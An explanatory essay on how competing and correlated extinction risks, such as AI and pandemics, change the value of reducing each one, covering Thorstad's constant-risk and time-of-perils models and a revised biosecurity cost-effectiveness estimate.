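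When AI risk is high, reducing it can be worth much more than reducing another risk by the same amount. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, a forum post, puts the risk at 90% for AI, 10% for biological threats and 1% for asteroids. (These add up to more than 100% because more than one disaster could be on its way.) Its example is someone who is better at stopping viruses than at making AI safe. Reducing AI risk by one percentage point is worth 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine times as much as reducing biological risk by one point, so this person should work on viruses only if they could reduce biological risk by more than nine times as many points as AI risk.

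The table shows how the comparison changes with the AI risk when the pandemic risk is 1%.

| Chance of AI-caused extinction | Value that pandemic work keeps | Value of a point off AI risk, relative to a point off pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.10 |
| 25% | 75% | 1.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.98 |
| 90% | 10% | 9.9 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 |

### The discount on AI safety work

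Other dangers lower the value of AI safety work in the same way. Someone saved from AI might still die in a pandemic or a nuclear war. If each of those has a 1% chance of killing everyone, AI safety work loses about 2% of its value.

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* give a larger loss. *Critical review of The Precipice* notes that AI accounts for roughly ten percentage points of his one-in-six total. If the AI risk is 10% and independent of the other risks, the others must total about 7.4%, since the chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.926, or five-sixths. Removing the AI risk would then lower the total from 16.7% to 7.4%. That is a fall of 9.3 points, so AI work is worth about 7% less than it would be if there were no other risks. Removing the other risks would lower the total to 10%, a fall of 6.7 points instead of 7.4, so work on them is worth 10% less because of the AI risk.

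The two falls add up to 15.9 points, less than the total risk of 16.7%. The remaining 0.7 points are the chance that both kinds of disaster would happen, in which case removing only one wouldn't prevent extinction.

Ord discusses how removing one extinction risk affects the value of removing another in an appendix to *The Precipice*. *A critique of The Precipice* disputes other parts of his chapter on comparing risks but calls his mathematics of combined risks "very solid". The effect is small when every risk is small, but when risks are large, removing one can make removing another much more valuable. If the risk of extinction is 90% from AI and 10% from pandemics, humanity has a 9% chance of survival. Eliminating the pandemic risk raises that chance to 10%. If AI had already been made safe, eliminating the pandemic risk would raise it from 90% to 100%, so the same work would be worth ten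 times as much.

A funder who judges each programme as if it faced the only danger will therefore sometimes approve too many. Martin and Pindyck (2015) make a similar point about cost-benefit analysis in *Averting Catastrophes*. They show that society shouldn't necessarily prevent every catastrophe, even when preventing each one would be worth the cost on its own. Suppose ending the 10% pandemic risk has a cost equivalent to a 3-point fall in the chance of survival. The programme is worth that cost if pandemics are the only danger, because it raises the chance of survival by 10 points. If AI also has a 90% chance of killing everyone, the programme adds only one point and is no longer worth it.

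### How people divide money between risks

Most people don't find this arithmetic intuitive. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked Americans to imagine dividing $100 million among projects against three independent disasters. The goal was to minimise the chance that any disaster happened. In the first experiment, 783 people passed the attention check.

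The best division depends on the chance of surviving each disaster, divided by the number of percentage points that the whole budget could add to that chance. The money should go first to the disaster with the lowest ratio. Spending there raises the ratio, and once it matches the next lowest, the two disasters should share the rest. For example, if the chances of surviving two disasters are 30% and 50%, and the whole budget could add 50 percentage points to either, the best plan spends 70% on the first and 30% on the second. This brings both chances to 65% and the chance of surviving both to 42%. An even split does almost as well, at 41%.

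Participants rightly gave more to the risks that money would reduce most. But they divided the budget too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. In a second experiment, some people also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster, but they did no better.

Elga and colleagues used probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%, so many of their imaginary worlds were far more dangerous than most forecasters think ours is. In one of their examples, raising one survival chance from 4% to 9% is better than raising another from 40% to 80%. A commenter on a forum post about the experiment objected that the effect nearly disappears if every risk is 10% or less, and Elga agreed that it would be modest. He calculated that, compared with cutting a percentage point from a 1% risk, cutting a point from a 10% risk is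 worth 10% more, and cutting a point from a 20% risk is worth about 24% more.

### Does the exact probability matter?

*Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*, a post by harsimony, argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would make AI the most important existential risk, because the others are probably smaller. On this view, knowing where the probability lies between 1% and 99% would change priorities very little.

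If a grant lowers a risk by a fixed number of percentage points, this claim is nearly right for most published forecasts. When the AI risk is 25% rather than 1%, lowering it by one point is only about a third more valuable, relative to lowering the pandemic risk by one point. But the claim fails when the AI risk is 99%, the top of harsimony's range. Lowering the AI risk by one point is then worth 99 times as much as lowering the pandemic risk by one point, and almost any other work to prevent extinction looks like a waste of money.

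In the comments, harsimony adds that cutting the risk from 10% to 1%, or from 99% to 90%, would multiply the expected value of the future by ten. Only the second cut does that, because it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, an increase of a tenth. Both cuts raise the chance of survival by nine percentage points, which is a better argument for treating them alike.

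The exact probability matters much more if a grant cuts a risk by a fraction of its size. A programme that removes a hundredth of the AI risk lowers it by 0.01 percentage points if the risk is 1%, and by 0.25 points if it is 25%. The quantity to compare is then r ÷ (1 − r), the odds of extinction. These odds rise 33-fold between 1% and 25%, almost entirely because the risk itself is 25 times larger. A funder whose alternative is a fixed pandemic programme could easily change their mind somewhere in that range.

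Carl Shulman, who works on setting priorities among risks, replied to harsimony that he would rather have widely trusted estimates of AI risk than billions of dollars to reduce it. Such estimates help people decide how much to spend on each cause and whether some plans, such as racing to build AGI before a rival, do good or harm. Suppose hurrying would raise the AI risk by a fifth but remove a separate 1% risk that the rival uses AI to kill everyone. Hurrying is probably worthwhile if the AI risk is 1%, because it adds only 0.2 percentage points, but it is a terrible idea if the AI risk is 25%, because it adds five.

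The precision needed therefore depends on the decision. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* criticizes Shulman for giving no thresholds, such as a probability below which racing would be acceptable. The threshold in the example is about 5%, but that figure depends entirely on the invented numbers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests asking which actions remain effective across the plausible conditions, since competing risks and opportunity costs still matter when nobody can estimate the probability precisely.

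Uncertainty about the AI risk doesn't complicate the basic rule much. A funder who gives equal weight to the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% can use the average, about 10%, and reduce the value of pandemic work by that much. This works only if the factors that make AI more dangerous than expected don't also make pandemics more dangerous. A commenter on the career model doubted that the risks are separate in this way, because some factors, such as humanity's ability to recover from a collapse, would affect several risks at once.

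### When the risks are connected

Whether pandemic work keeps its value depends on what would happen next to the people it saves. In the table, the risks stay at 25% for AI and 1% for pandemics, and only the connection between them changes.

| Connection | Total risk | Gain from ending pandemic risk | Gain from ending AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two never threaten the same world | 26% | 1 point | 25 points |
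| Independent | 25.75% | 0.75 points | 24.75 points |
| A pandemic would kill everyone only where AI would too | 25% | 0 points | 24 points |

In the first row, the risks are mutually exclusive, so everyone saved from a pandemic is also safe from AI, and pandemic work keeps its full value. In the last row, pandemic work has no value on its own.

Preventing one cause of extinction can lower the total risk by less than forecasts seem to imply. Humanity can die out only once, so if forecasters state the chance that each danger will be the one that kills us, their figures must add up to the total. A funder could easily assume that preventing one of these dangers would lower the total by its full figure. But if a pandemic would kill everyone in 2040 and an AI would otherwise have done so in 2050, stopping the pandemic would only delay extinction by ten years.

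*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes Ord's view that we should "expect some positive correlation between most pairs of risks" and reports his advice to test a conclusion under independence and both extremes of correlation. If he is right about the correlation, the truth usually lies between the last two rows, and pandemic work loses more value than the simple rule implies.

A common cause can make the two risks positively correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that the world's governments are competent, in which case both risks are zero. If they aren't, the AI risk is 50% and the pandemic risk is 2%. The average risks are still 25% and 1%, but ending the pandemic risk now adds only half a percentage point to the chance of survival, because all the pandemics it prevents would have happened in the world where AI is most dangerous.

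Working on the common cause looks much better. Making governments competent would raise the chance of survival from 74.5% to 100%. Ord suggests war between great powers as a real example of a common cause. He guesses that if we could be sure of avoiding one for a century, his one-in-six risk would fall by about a tenth, which is more than a percentage point. That makes such a war a larger contributor than most of the individual dangers he examined, even if it never killed everyone directly.

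AI may make other disasters more likely. If it helped people design viruses, it might raise the pandemic risk from 1% to 4%. If there were also a separate 25% risk that AI kills everyone by other means, ending the pandemic risk would add 4 × 0.75 = 3 percentage points to the chance of survival, compared with one point in a world without advanced AI. Pandemic work becomes more valuable overall if AI multiplies the pandemic risk by more than 1 ÷ (1 − r), where r is the separate AI risk. That threshold is 1.33 when r is 25% and 10 when r is 90%. The same calculation applies to nuclear war if competition over AI brings great powers into conflict.

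The funder has to avoid double-counting viruses that people design with AI. If the 25% already includes them, the pandemic risk should exclude them. Biosecurity work would then also reduce part of the AI risk, though an AI trying to kill everyone might find another method.

Multiplying the risks can also miss extinction caused by a combination of disasters. Animal species often die out from several causes at once, and *Combination existential risks* (Brennan 2019) considers whether humans could too. For example, a nuclear war might leave a small population that a pandemic then kills. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of happening, and humanity would survive either one alone but not both. A list of separate extinction risks would put each at zero, but together they create a 1% risk of extinction, and preventing either one would remove all of it.

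*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects that researchers, including Ord, treat dangers as nearly independent, which makes it seem sensible to ask which is biggest. This is a little unfair to Ord, given what he wrote about correlation and war, but it is a good reason to treat a figure like 1.32 as at most a rough guide.

### If the pandemic would come first

The order of two independent disasters doesn't affect the chance of surviving both. It does affect how much life people get in between.

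Suppose a pandemic would kill everyone at the end of year five, and there is a 90% chance that AI would kill everyone at the end of year fifteen. Preventing the pandemic gives everyone ten more years for certain, then a 10% chance of living beyond them. For a funder who counts only the next forty years, that is 10 + 0.1 × 25 = 12.5 expected years, compared with 35 if there were no AI risk, so the work keeps about 36% of its value. For a funder who cares mainly about the next million years, the ten years add almost nothing, and the work keeps about 10% of its value. If the AI danger came in year five and the pandemic in year fifteen, the work would keep 10% of its value for both funders.

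Advanced AI may arrive well before the end of the century, so only part of this century's pandemic risk comes before it. Still, work to prevent pandemics that could cause extinction also prevents many that would kill thousands or millions of people without threatening humanity. Those benefits can begin within a few years, and AI risk discounts them no more than it discounts the benefits of other work on the same schedule.

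### Which risk is easier to reduce?

Most of the comparisons so far have been between taking one percentage point off each risk, but the same money may not reduce both risks equally. Suppose a $100 million grant would take 0.01 points off the AI risk or 0.05 points off a 1% pandemic risk. If the AI risk is 25%, the pandemic grant adds 0.0375 points to the chance of survival and the AI grant adds 0.0099, so the pandemic grant is nearly four times as good. A point off the AI risk is worth 1.32 times as much as a point off the pandemic risk, but the pandemic grant removes five times as many points. If the AI risk is 90%, the pandemic grant adds only 0.005 points and the AI grant is about twice as good.

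Money may go further against pandemics than against AI. *A critique of The Precipice* argues that scientists understand biological threats fairly well, and that the remaining obstacles are mostly concrete problems of engineering and regulation. Researchers understand much less about how AI might cause a catastrophe, so it is harder to know what to fund. The critique faults Ord for making little attempt to estimate this difference. He recommends dividing the world's resources in proportion to each risk when all are equally tractable or nobody knows which are more tractable. The critique traces this principle to an article that offered it as a conjecture.

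On the other hand, ending a 1% pandemic risk completely would add only 0.75 percentage points to the chance of survival when the AI risk is 25%. AI safety work could add as much by cutting the AI risk from 25% to about 24.2%, a relative reduction of about 3%. A very large AI budget could therefore be justified even if the first few million dollars would do more good against pandemics.

To choose between the two grants, the funder would need to know how many points each would take off. A commenter pointed this out to harsimony, who agreed but didn't know of any work that tried to estimate directly how much different projects would reduce the danger from AI.

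## Why might high risk in every century lower the value of surviving this one?

The comparisons so far covered a single period, such as the rest of this century, and ignored what happens to the survivors afterwards. If every later century is as dangerous as this one, the people a funder saves from AI or a pandemic can't expect a long future, so saving them is worth less than it would be in a safer world.

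The philosopher David Thorstad developed this argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Adamczewski's manuscript, *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018), appears under the name Thomas Sittler. Thorstad's later paper, *High risk, low reward*, contains the fullest version and treats every existential catastrophe as an extinction, which keeps the mathematics simple.

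### The same risk in every century

Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the chance that humanity goes extinct in any given century. Both stay the same for ever. If a century counts only when humanity survives to the end of it, the expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

There is a quick way to add up this endless series. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it has gained one century, worth v, and it then has exactly the same prospects as before, worth V. So

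V = (1 − r) × (v + V),

which rearranges to

V = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 1% it is worth 99 centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999. By Sittler's formula, half of the expected value at 1% risk falls within the next 69 centuries, so most of what is at stake lies within thousands of years and almost none of it lies millions of years away.

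Now suppose that a funder can lower the risk in this century but not in any later one. Surviving this century is worth v + V, which simplifies to v/r. That is five centuries if r is 20% and a hundred if r is 1%. An absolute reduction, which takes f percentage points off the risk, adds f to the chance of survival, so its value is

f × v/r.

Reducing this century's extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk in every century is 20%, and a whole century if it is 1%. Someone who thinks the risk is twenty times as high should therefore value the same reduction one-twentieth as much.

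A relative reduction removes a fraction f of the risk, whatever its size. It takes off f × r points, each worth v/r, and the r cancels:

f × r × v/r = fv.

If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, surviving this one gives humanity an expected five centuries, counting this one. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, which adds half a century to humanity's expected future. If the risk is 2% per century, halving it for this century raises the chance of survival by only one point, but survival then gives an expected fifty centuries, so the gain is still half a century. Removing this century's risk entirely adds one century, however large the risk per century is.

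At high risk, the people saved this century have a one in five chance of dying out in the next, and the same chance in the century after that. At low risk, they would have a long future, but they would probably have had one anyway, so there was little risk for the funder to reduce. Ord, whom Sittler quotes, concluded that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes."

A century of human life is still very valuable. With ten billion people alive, it amounts to a trillion years of life, so cutting the risk by a hundredth is worth ten billion life-years. But projects that reduce the risk only slightly no longer automatically look worthwhile. Cutting the risk by a trillionth would be worth about one year of one person's life, and *High risk, low reward* suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

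This is very different from a popular way of valuing survival, which multiplies the size of the future by the reduction in risk. The future in such calculations can be enormous. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) gives an example with 10⁵² people. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) discusses a more modest case from Nick Bostrom, in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom calculated that lowering the chance of catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

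If the extinction risk is 20% in every century, a planet of a billion people that survives this century will have an expected five billion future lives. Reducing this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth fifty lives.

The two answers differ because Bostrom's figure applies to the cumulative risk over a billion years, while a funder today mostly affects the risk in this century. The two are easily confused because both are often called "the risk of extinction". A tiny change in cumulative risk can also require an enormous change in the risk per century. If the risk were constant, it would have to be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years.

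### If the future improves or the reduction lasts

Later centuries might be worth more than this one because more people will be alive or their lives will be better and longer. In the linear version of the model, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one. With quadratic growth it is worth a hundred times as much, and with cubic growth a thousand times.

The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in units of the present century's value. The last row assumes instead that there is no growth and that the funder can cut the risk by a tenth in every century at once.

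| Assumption | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear growth | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic growth | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |
| No growth, risk cut in every century | 0.56 | 5.6 | 56 | 556 |

If each century is more valuable than the last, survival is worth more at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger when risk is low. The most valuable centuries are the distant ones, and high risk reduces the chance of reaching those the most. Under linear growth, the value of a relative reduction in risk is fv/r, so a hundredfold increase in risk divides that value by 100. Under quadratic growth, the value is fv(2 − r)/r², and raising the risk from 0.2% to 20% divides it by about 11,000.

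Cubic growth could come from settling space in all directions at a constant speed, since the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. With that growth and a 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth sixty centuries like the present one, which is a large gain. But the growth would have to start soon. If it took a thousand years to begin, humanity would have only an 11% chance of surviving that long. *High risk, low reward* also points out that demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

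If the value of each century grows exponentially, fast enough growth can offset any constant risk of extinction. With a 20% risk per century, the expected value of the future would be infinite if each century were worth at least 25% more than the last, because later centuries would no longer count for less. That seems a good reason to distrust the assumption that exponential growth continues forever. Income per person growing at 2.1% a year, for instance, would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

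The last row of the table follows from the formula for V. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century leaves a risk of 18%, which makes the future worth 0.82 ÷ 0.18, or 4.56 centuries, instead of four. Cutting the risk by 90% in every century, which would be an extraordinary achievement, leaves a risk of 2% and adds 45 centuries to the future's value.

Ord has suggested that a reduction in risk might last, because the experience of controlling nuclear arms might help with later weapons and stable institutions for dealing with new dangers could keep working for a long time. But removing all risk for ten centuries adds only ten centuries' worth of value here, so institutions would have to work for far longer than any has so far to produce an astronomical benefit.

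However, if someone could permanently reduce the risk to a given level, pessimism would make little difference to the value of doing so. Cutting the risk per century from 20% to 0.1% is worth 995 centuries, while cutting it from 1% to 0.1% is worth 900. Harris makes this point in *Summary*, a short account of the paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and adds that if the pessimist is right, the risk has to fall much further to reach the same level.

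### A biosecurity programme

To see whether these models could change a spending decision, Thorstad tests them on a well-known estimate from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). In that paper, Millett and Snyder-Beattie imagine spending $250 billion to bring every country's health systems for people and animals up to minimum international standards. They assume this would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. They chose a low figure because anyone designing a disease to kill everyone would probably also design it to defeat medical countermeasures.

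Their formula for the cost of a year of life is

C ÷ (N × L × R),

where C is the $250 billion, N the expected number of extinctions from biological threats in a century, L the number of life-years that an extinction would destroy, and R the 1% reduction. For L they use about 10¹⁶, which is ten billion people living for a million years.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate N in three ways, and warn that all three are rough. The first uses a survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one. The second takes the chance that research on dangerous viruses causes a pandemic and multiplies it by a guess that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity. The third extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks.

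With the 2% estimate, the programme saves 0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01, or two trillion, years of life. Each costs 12.5 cents.

Thorstad objects that this leaves out background risk, the extinction risk that the programme doesn't affect. Humanity could survive a pandemic and still die out for some other reason long before the million years are over.

Suppose the biological risk is 2% a century and the total risk is 20%. For simplicity, this example assumes that biological and other disasters never happen in the same century, so the total is the sum of their risks. The programme lowers the biological risk to 1.98% and the total to 19.98%.

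If extinction risk falls from 20% to 19.98% in every century, the expected future grows from 4 centuries to 0.8002 ÷ 0.1998, or about 4.005. The extra 0.005 centuries contain five billion years of life, at $50 each.

If it lowers the risk only in this century, the chance of survival rises by 0.02 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. The gain is 0.0002 × 5 = 0.001 centuries, or a billion years of life, at a cost of $250 per year.

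The next table gives the cost of a year of life for all three ways of estimating the biological risk.

| Estimate of biological risk | Original | r = 1%, every century | r = 1%, this century | r = 20%, every century | r = 20%, this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125–5 | $0.25–5 | $25–500 | $50–2,000 | $250–10,000 |
| Virus research | $31–1,600 | $30–1,500 | $3,000–150,000 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
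| Past wars and attacks | $18–50 | $18–50 | $1,800–5,000 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

The revised figures in the survey row differ from Thorstad's because his 2023 working paper contains two slips. It gives the survey's low estimate as 0.5% instead of 0.05%, which makes his upper figures in that row ten times too small. It also gives $13 where the table has $25. The $13 figure assumes a biological risk of 2%, which can't be right because the total risk is only 1%. The other figures are from the same working paper, which preceded the journal article *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024) in *Ethics*.

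If the risk is 1% per century, cutting it in every century gives almost exactly the original figures, but only by coincidence. Survivors can expect about 100 centuries, and a programme that works in each of them does 100 times as much good as one that works only once. Multiplying the two gives 10,000, which is also the number of centuries in the original million years.

The columns for this century alone are the fairer comparison. Thorstad reads the original estimate as covering a 1% cut in risk in every century, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the $250 billion as the price of one century's protection. They get 12.5 cents by lowering the risk once and then assuming that the survivors last the full million years. The $250 figure is 2,000 times as high only because it assumes that the survivors last five centuries instead of 10,000.

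### Is $250 too much?

Thorstad uses a benchmark of $100 per year of life, based on GiveWell's estimate that the best global health programmes save a life for several thousand dollars. The biosecurity programme beats this benchmark at $50 per year of life but not at $250. Of the figures for this century alone, only some in the survey row at a 1% risk beat it, and many of the others miss it by a factor of ten or more.

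Background risk should also lower the value of global health work, but only slightly. A risk of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year. A child saved by a bed net might live for another sixty years, and this risk would reduce those expected years by about 6%. The benchmark would therefore rise to about $107.

Most of the revised costs are still low by the standards of rich countries' health services. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that these countries usually consider anything under $100,000 a reasonable price for a year of healthy life. A government buying for its own citizens might therefore approve the programme at $250, while a donor might fund bed nets instead.

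Both calculations also leave out most of what the programme would do. Better health systems would prevent or contain ordinary pandemics, at least a fifth of them by the World Bank's estimate. Suppose the world can expect one pandemic this century as deadly as the influenza of 1918, which killed more than 50 million people. Preventing a fifth of those deaths, at fifty years of life each, would save 500 million life-years. That adds almost nothing to the two trillion life-years from preventing extinction in one calculation, but it adds half as much again to the one billion in the other, lowering the cost per life-year from $250 to about $167.

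A high extinction risk in every century lowers the estimated value of surviving this one, just as impatience would. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated their calculation with a discount rate of 1% a year, for policymakers who care mainly about the near future, and the 12.5 cents became $770. *High risk, low reward* suggests that people who resist giving the distant future so much weight might not need pure time preference. If they believe that the risk is high and will stay high, uncertainty about survival will already account for most of the discounting.

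### Why optimists have the stronger case

In the constant-risk model, the value of cutting one danger by a fraction f in this century is

f × (b ÷ r) × v,

where b is the size of that danger and r is the total. All that matters is the danger's share of the total. If the $250 billion removed a hundredth of all extinction risk, a year of life would cost $25. Biological threats make up a tenth of the risk in the example, so the cost is ten times as high.

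If AI proved more dangerous than people thought and raised the total risk in every century from 20% to 40%, the biosecurity programme would cost $500 per year of life. If the total risk were only 4%, it would cost $50. A funder who expects high risk in every century therefore has less reason to pay for biosecurity.

People who want more work on extinction risk tend to argue that the danger is very high, and sceptics reply that it is low. Thorstad points out that if the risk is the same in every century, each side's claim about the danger supports the other side's conclusion.

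Ord broadly agreed in a forum discussion of the paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He wrote that he had made much the same point in *The Precipice*, which notes that people who think the risk is low usually give that as a reason not to work on it. He was surprised to find the book cited for something else.

The reversal is weaker if low risks are harder to reduce. Sittler, again following Ord, expects each percentage point of risk to be much harder to remove when few are left. That was the reason for considering relative reductions, and a given relative reduction in total risk has the same value for optimists and pessimists. The work still has more value for optimists when a funder removes a fixed number of percentage points or works on one danger among many.

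The reversal also depends on using the same r for this century and for all the others. Let s be the risk this century and r the risk in each later one. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

f × s × v/r.

Reducing extinction risk this century is more valuable when that risk, s, is higher, and less valuable only when the risk in each later century, r, is higher. If later centuries carry a 1% risk, halving a 20% risk now is worth ten centuries, and halving a 2% risk now is worth one. The constant-risk model assumes the same risk in every century, so raising s also raises r.

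Someone who worries about AI can think the risk is high this century without thinking it will be high in every century. AI is usually considered a transition risk, meaning one that falls once the transition to advanced AI is over. The forecasts of AI-caused extinction stop at 2100 or give no date, so they don't show how dangerous a later century, such as the twenty-third, will be.

### High risk for one century only

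The biosecurity example shows how much the value of surviving this century depends on the risk in later centuries. In each version of the example, the biological risk this century is 2%, the total risk is 20%, and the programme cuts the biological risk by 1% this century only. Only the risk after this century changes.

| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Cost per year of life |
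|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | $250 |
| 8% | 12.5 | $100 |
| 1% | 100 | $12.50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $1.25 |
| None for a million years | 10,000 | $0.125 |

If the danger lasts one century and then disappears, the original figure of 12.5 cents is correct, even though this century is as dangerous as Thorstad supposes. The programme beats the $100 benchmark as long as the later risk is below 8% a century. Reducing extinction risk is therefore not cost-effective in this example only if the distant future is also very dangerous.

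Risk might stay high in every century. Sittler borrows an image from Bostrom, who compares inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless, but a black ball would destroy the civilisation that drew it. If the urn never runs out, each century brings new danger, however well people have learned to handle the old inventions. But if most of the risk comes from a few causes, a humanity that had survived for a thousand centuries would almost certainly have dealt with them, so it would be very strange to assume that it still faced the original risk.

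Nobody knows which picture is right, and being unsure between two constant rates gives a longer expected future than a constant rate midway between them. The Stern Review's risk of 0.1% a year gives humanity about 1,000 more years, and Ng's 0.01% gives it 10,000. Someone who finds them equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.018%. As *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out, this is much closer to Ng's rate than to Stern's. The lower rate has more influence because its longer future contributes most of the average.

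In the biosecurity example, suppose the funder sees a 99% chance that the risk will stay at 20% for ever and a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.1% after this century. The expected value of surviving this century triples, from 5 centuries to about 15. The cost of a year of life falls from $250 to $84, so the programme beats the benchmark again.

Ord made this kind of reply in the forum discussion. The nautilus, a shelled relative of the squid, has survived for about 500 million years, so very low rates of extinction do occur. If humanity has even a one in 400 chance of lasting as long, that alone adds 1.25 million years to its expected future, more than the million years implied by Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of 10¹⁶ life-years. By the same reasoning, Bostrom's example requires only some chance that the risk will fall to almost nothing for a billion years, without a funder having to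 bring it down that far. Ord thought it was more contentious to assume that the risk stays high. Someone asked why in reply, and called this the heart of the disagreement.

Ord did see a problem with his own side's figures, because an expected value can be correct and still come mostly from a very unlikely outcome. In the $84 example, two-thirds of the expected benefit comes from the 1% chance that the world becomes safe. Some people doubt that a funder should choose between projects by expected value in such cases.

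Thorstad also notes, in a footnote to his working paper, that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the biological risk and the length of the future separately and then multiplied them, even though the worlds with the most risk are also likely to have the shortest futures. Ord wished the paper had said more about this.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. In the safe world, there is no biological risk and humanity lasts a million years. In the dangerous world, every century carries a 4% biological risk and a 20% total risk. The average biological risk is 2%, and surviving this century is worth about 5,000 centuries on average. Multiplying these averages to estimate the programme's benefit gives a cost of 25 cents per year of life. But the programme can prevent an extinction only in the dangerous world, where survivors can expect five centuries, so the true cost is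 $250 per year of life. The chance of a long future makes the programme more valuable only if a world that is dangerous now could later become safe.

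## How much is survival worth if the danger soon passes?

If every century is as dangerous as this one, preventing extinction now gives humanity only a short future. The *time of perils* hypothesis says instead that extinction risk is high now but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives the present period.

The name "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), in which he imagined the same story unfolding on many planets. Intelligent creatures discover science, realise that it can save or take lives on a vast scale, and soon have the means to destroy themselves. Some civilisations set limits on what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

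The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history". MacAskill notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that Parfit's books assert this without arguing for it. Parfit did give a reason in a 2015 talk, where he said that a large asteroid could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, so the danger should fall once people have settled others.

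MacAskill points out that high danger now justifies spending now only if people can reduce the danger and it is unusually high compared with later dangers. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% this century, 60% in the next and almost nothing afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point raises the chance of surviving both centuries from 32% to 32.4%. Cutting the next century's risk by one point raises it to 32.8%, so a funder who could do either should save the money for the next century.

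### The value of reaching safety

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad builds the hypothesis into the constant-risk model. For N centuries, starting with this one, the risk of extinction is r per century. If humanity gets through them all, the risk falls to r_l for good. With v again standing for the value of a century of human life, the safe future is worth

W = v(1 − r_l)/r_l.

If the later risk is 0.1% a century, W is 999 centuries.

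Now suppose a funder removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The value of doing so is

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × W.

Everything before the plus sign is the extra life that people can expect during the dangerous centuries. This part is at most fv, the value of the same work if the danger never passes.

The rest of the value comes from a better chance of reaching safety. The funder's work raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. To gain W, humanity must then survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, which has a probability of (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹. Since W can be hundreds or thousands of centuries, this part makes up nearly all of the total when the dangerous period is short.

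For example, suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, and the funder cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The extra expected survival during the two dangerous centuries is worth 0.1 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.036 centuries. The better chance of reaching safety is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 999, or about 15.98 centuries. The total is just over 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20% forever.

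The next table, from the same paper, gives the value of this 10% cut for other assumptions, in centuries like the present one. (The paper's text gives 160 centuries for the case above, but that is the figure for a later risk of 0.01%.)

| Risk in each later century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
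| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts fifty centuries, it hardly matters how safe the world becomes afterwards, because even if humanity survives this century, it has only about a one in 56,000 chance of surviving the other 49.

Thorstad compares this with two ways of facing death. In the first, you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but if you survive you will probably live a long and happy life. It makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. In the second, you face the same 20% chance every day for a year. Your chance of surviving the year is less than one in 10³⁵ whatever you do this weekend, so you would do better to spend the money on enjoying the time you have. Similarly, a funder who expects a very long time of perils should lean towards work that helps people soon, such as the water pipes.

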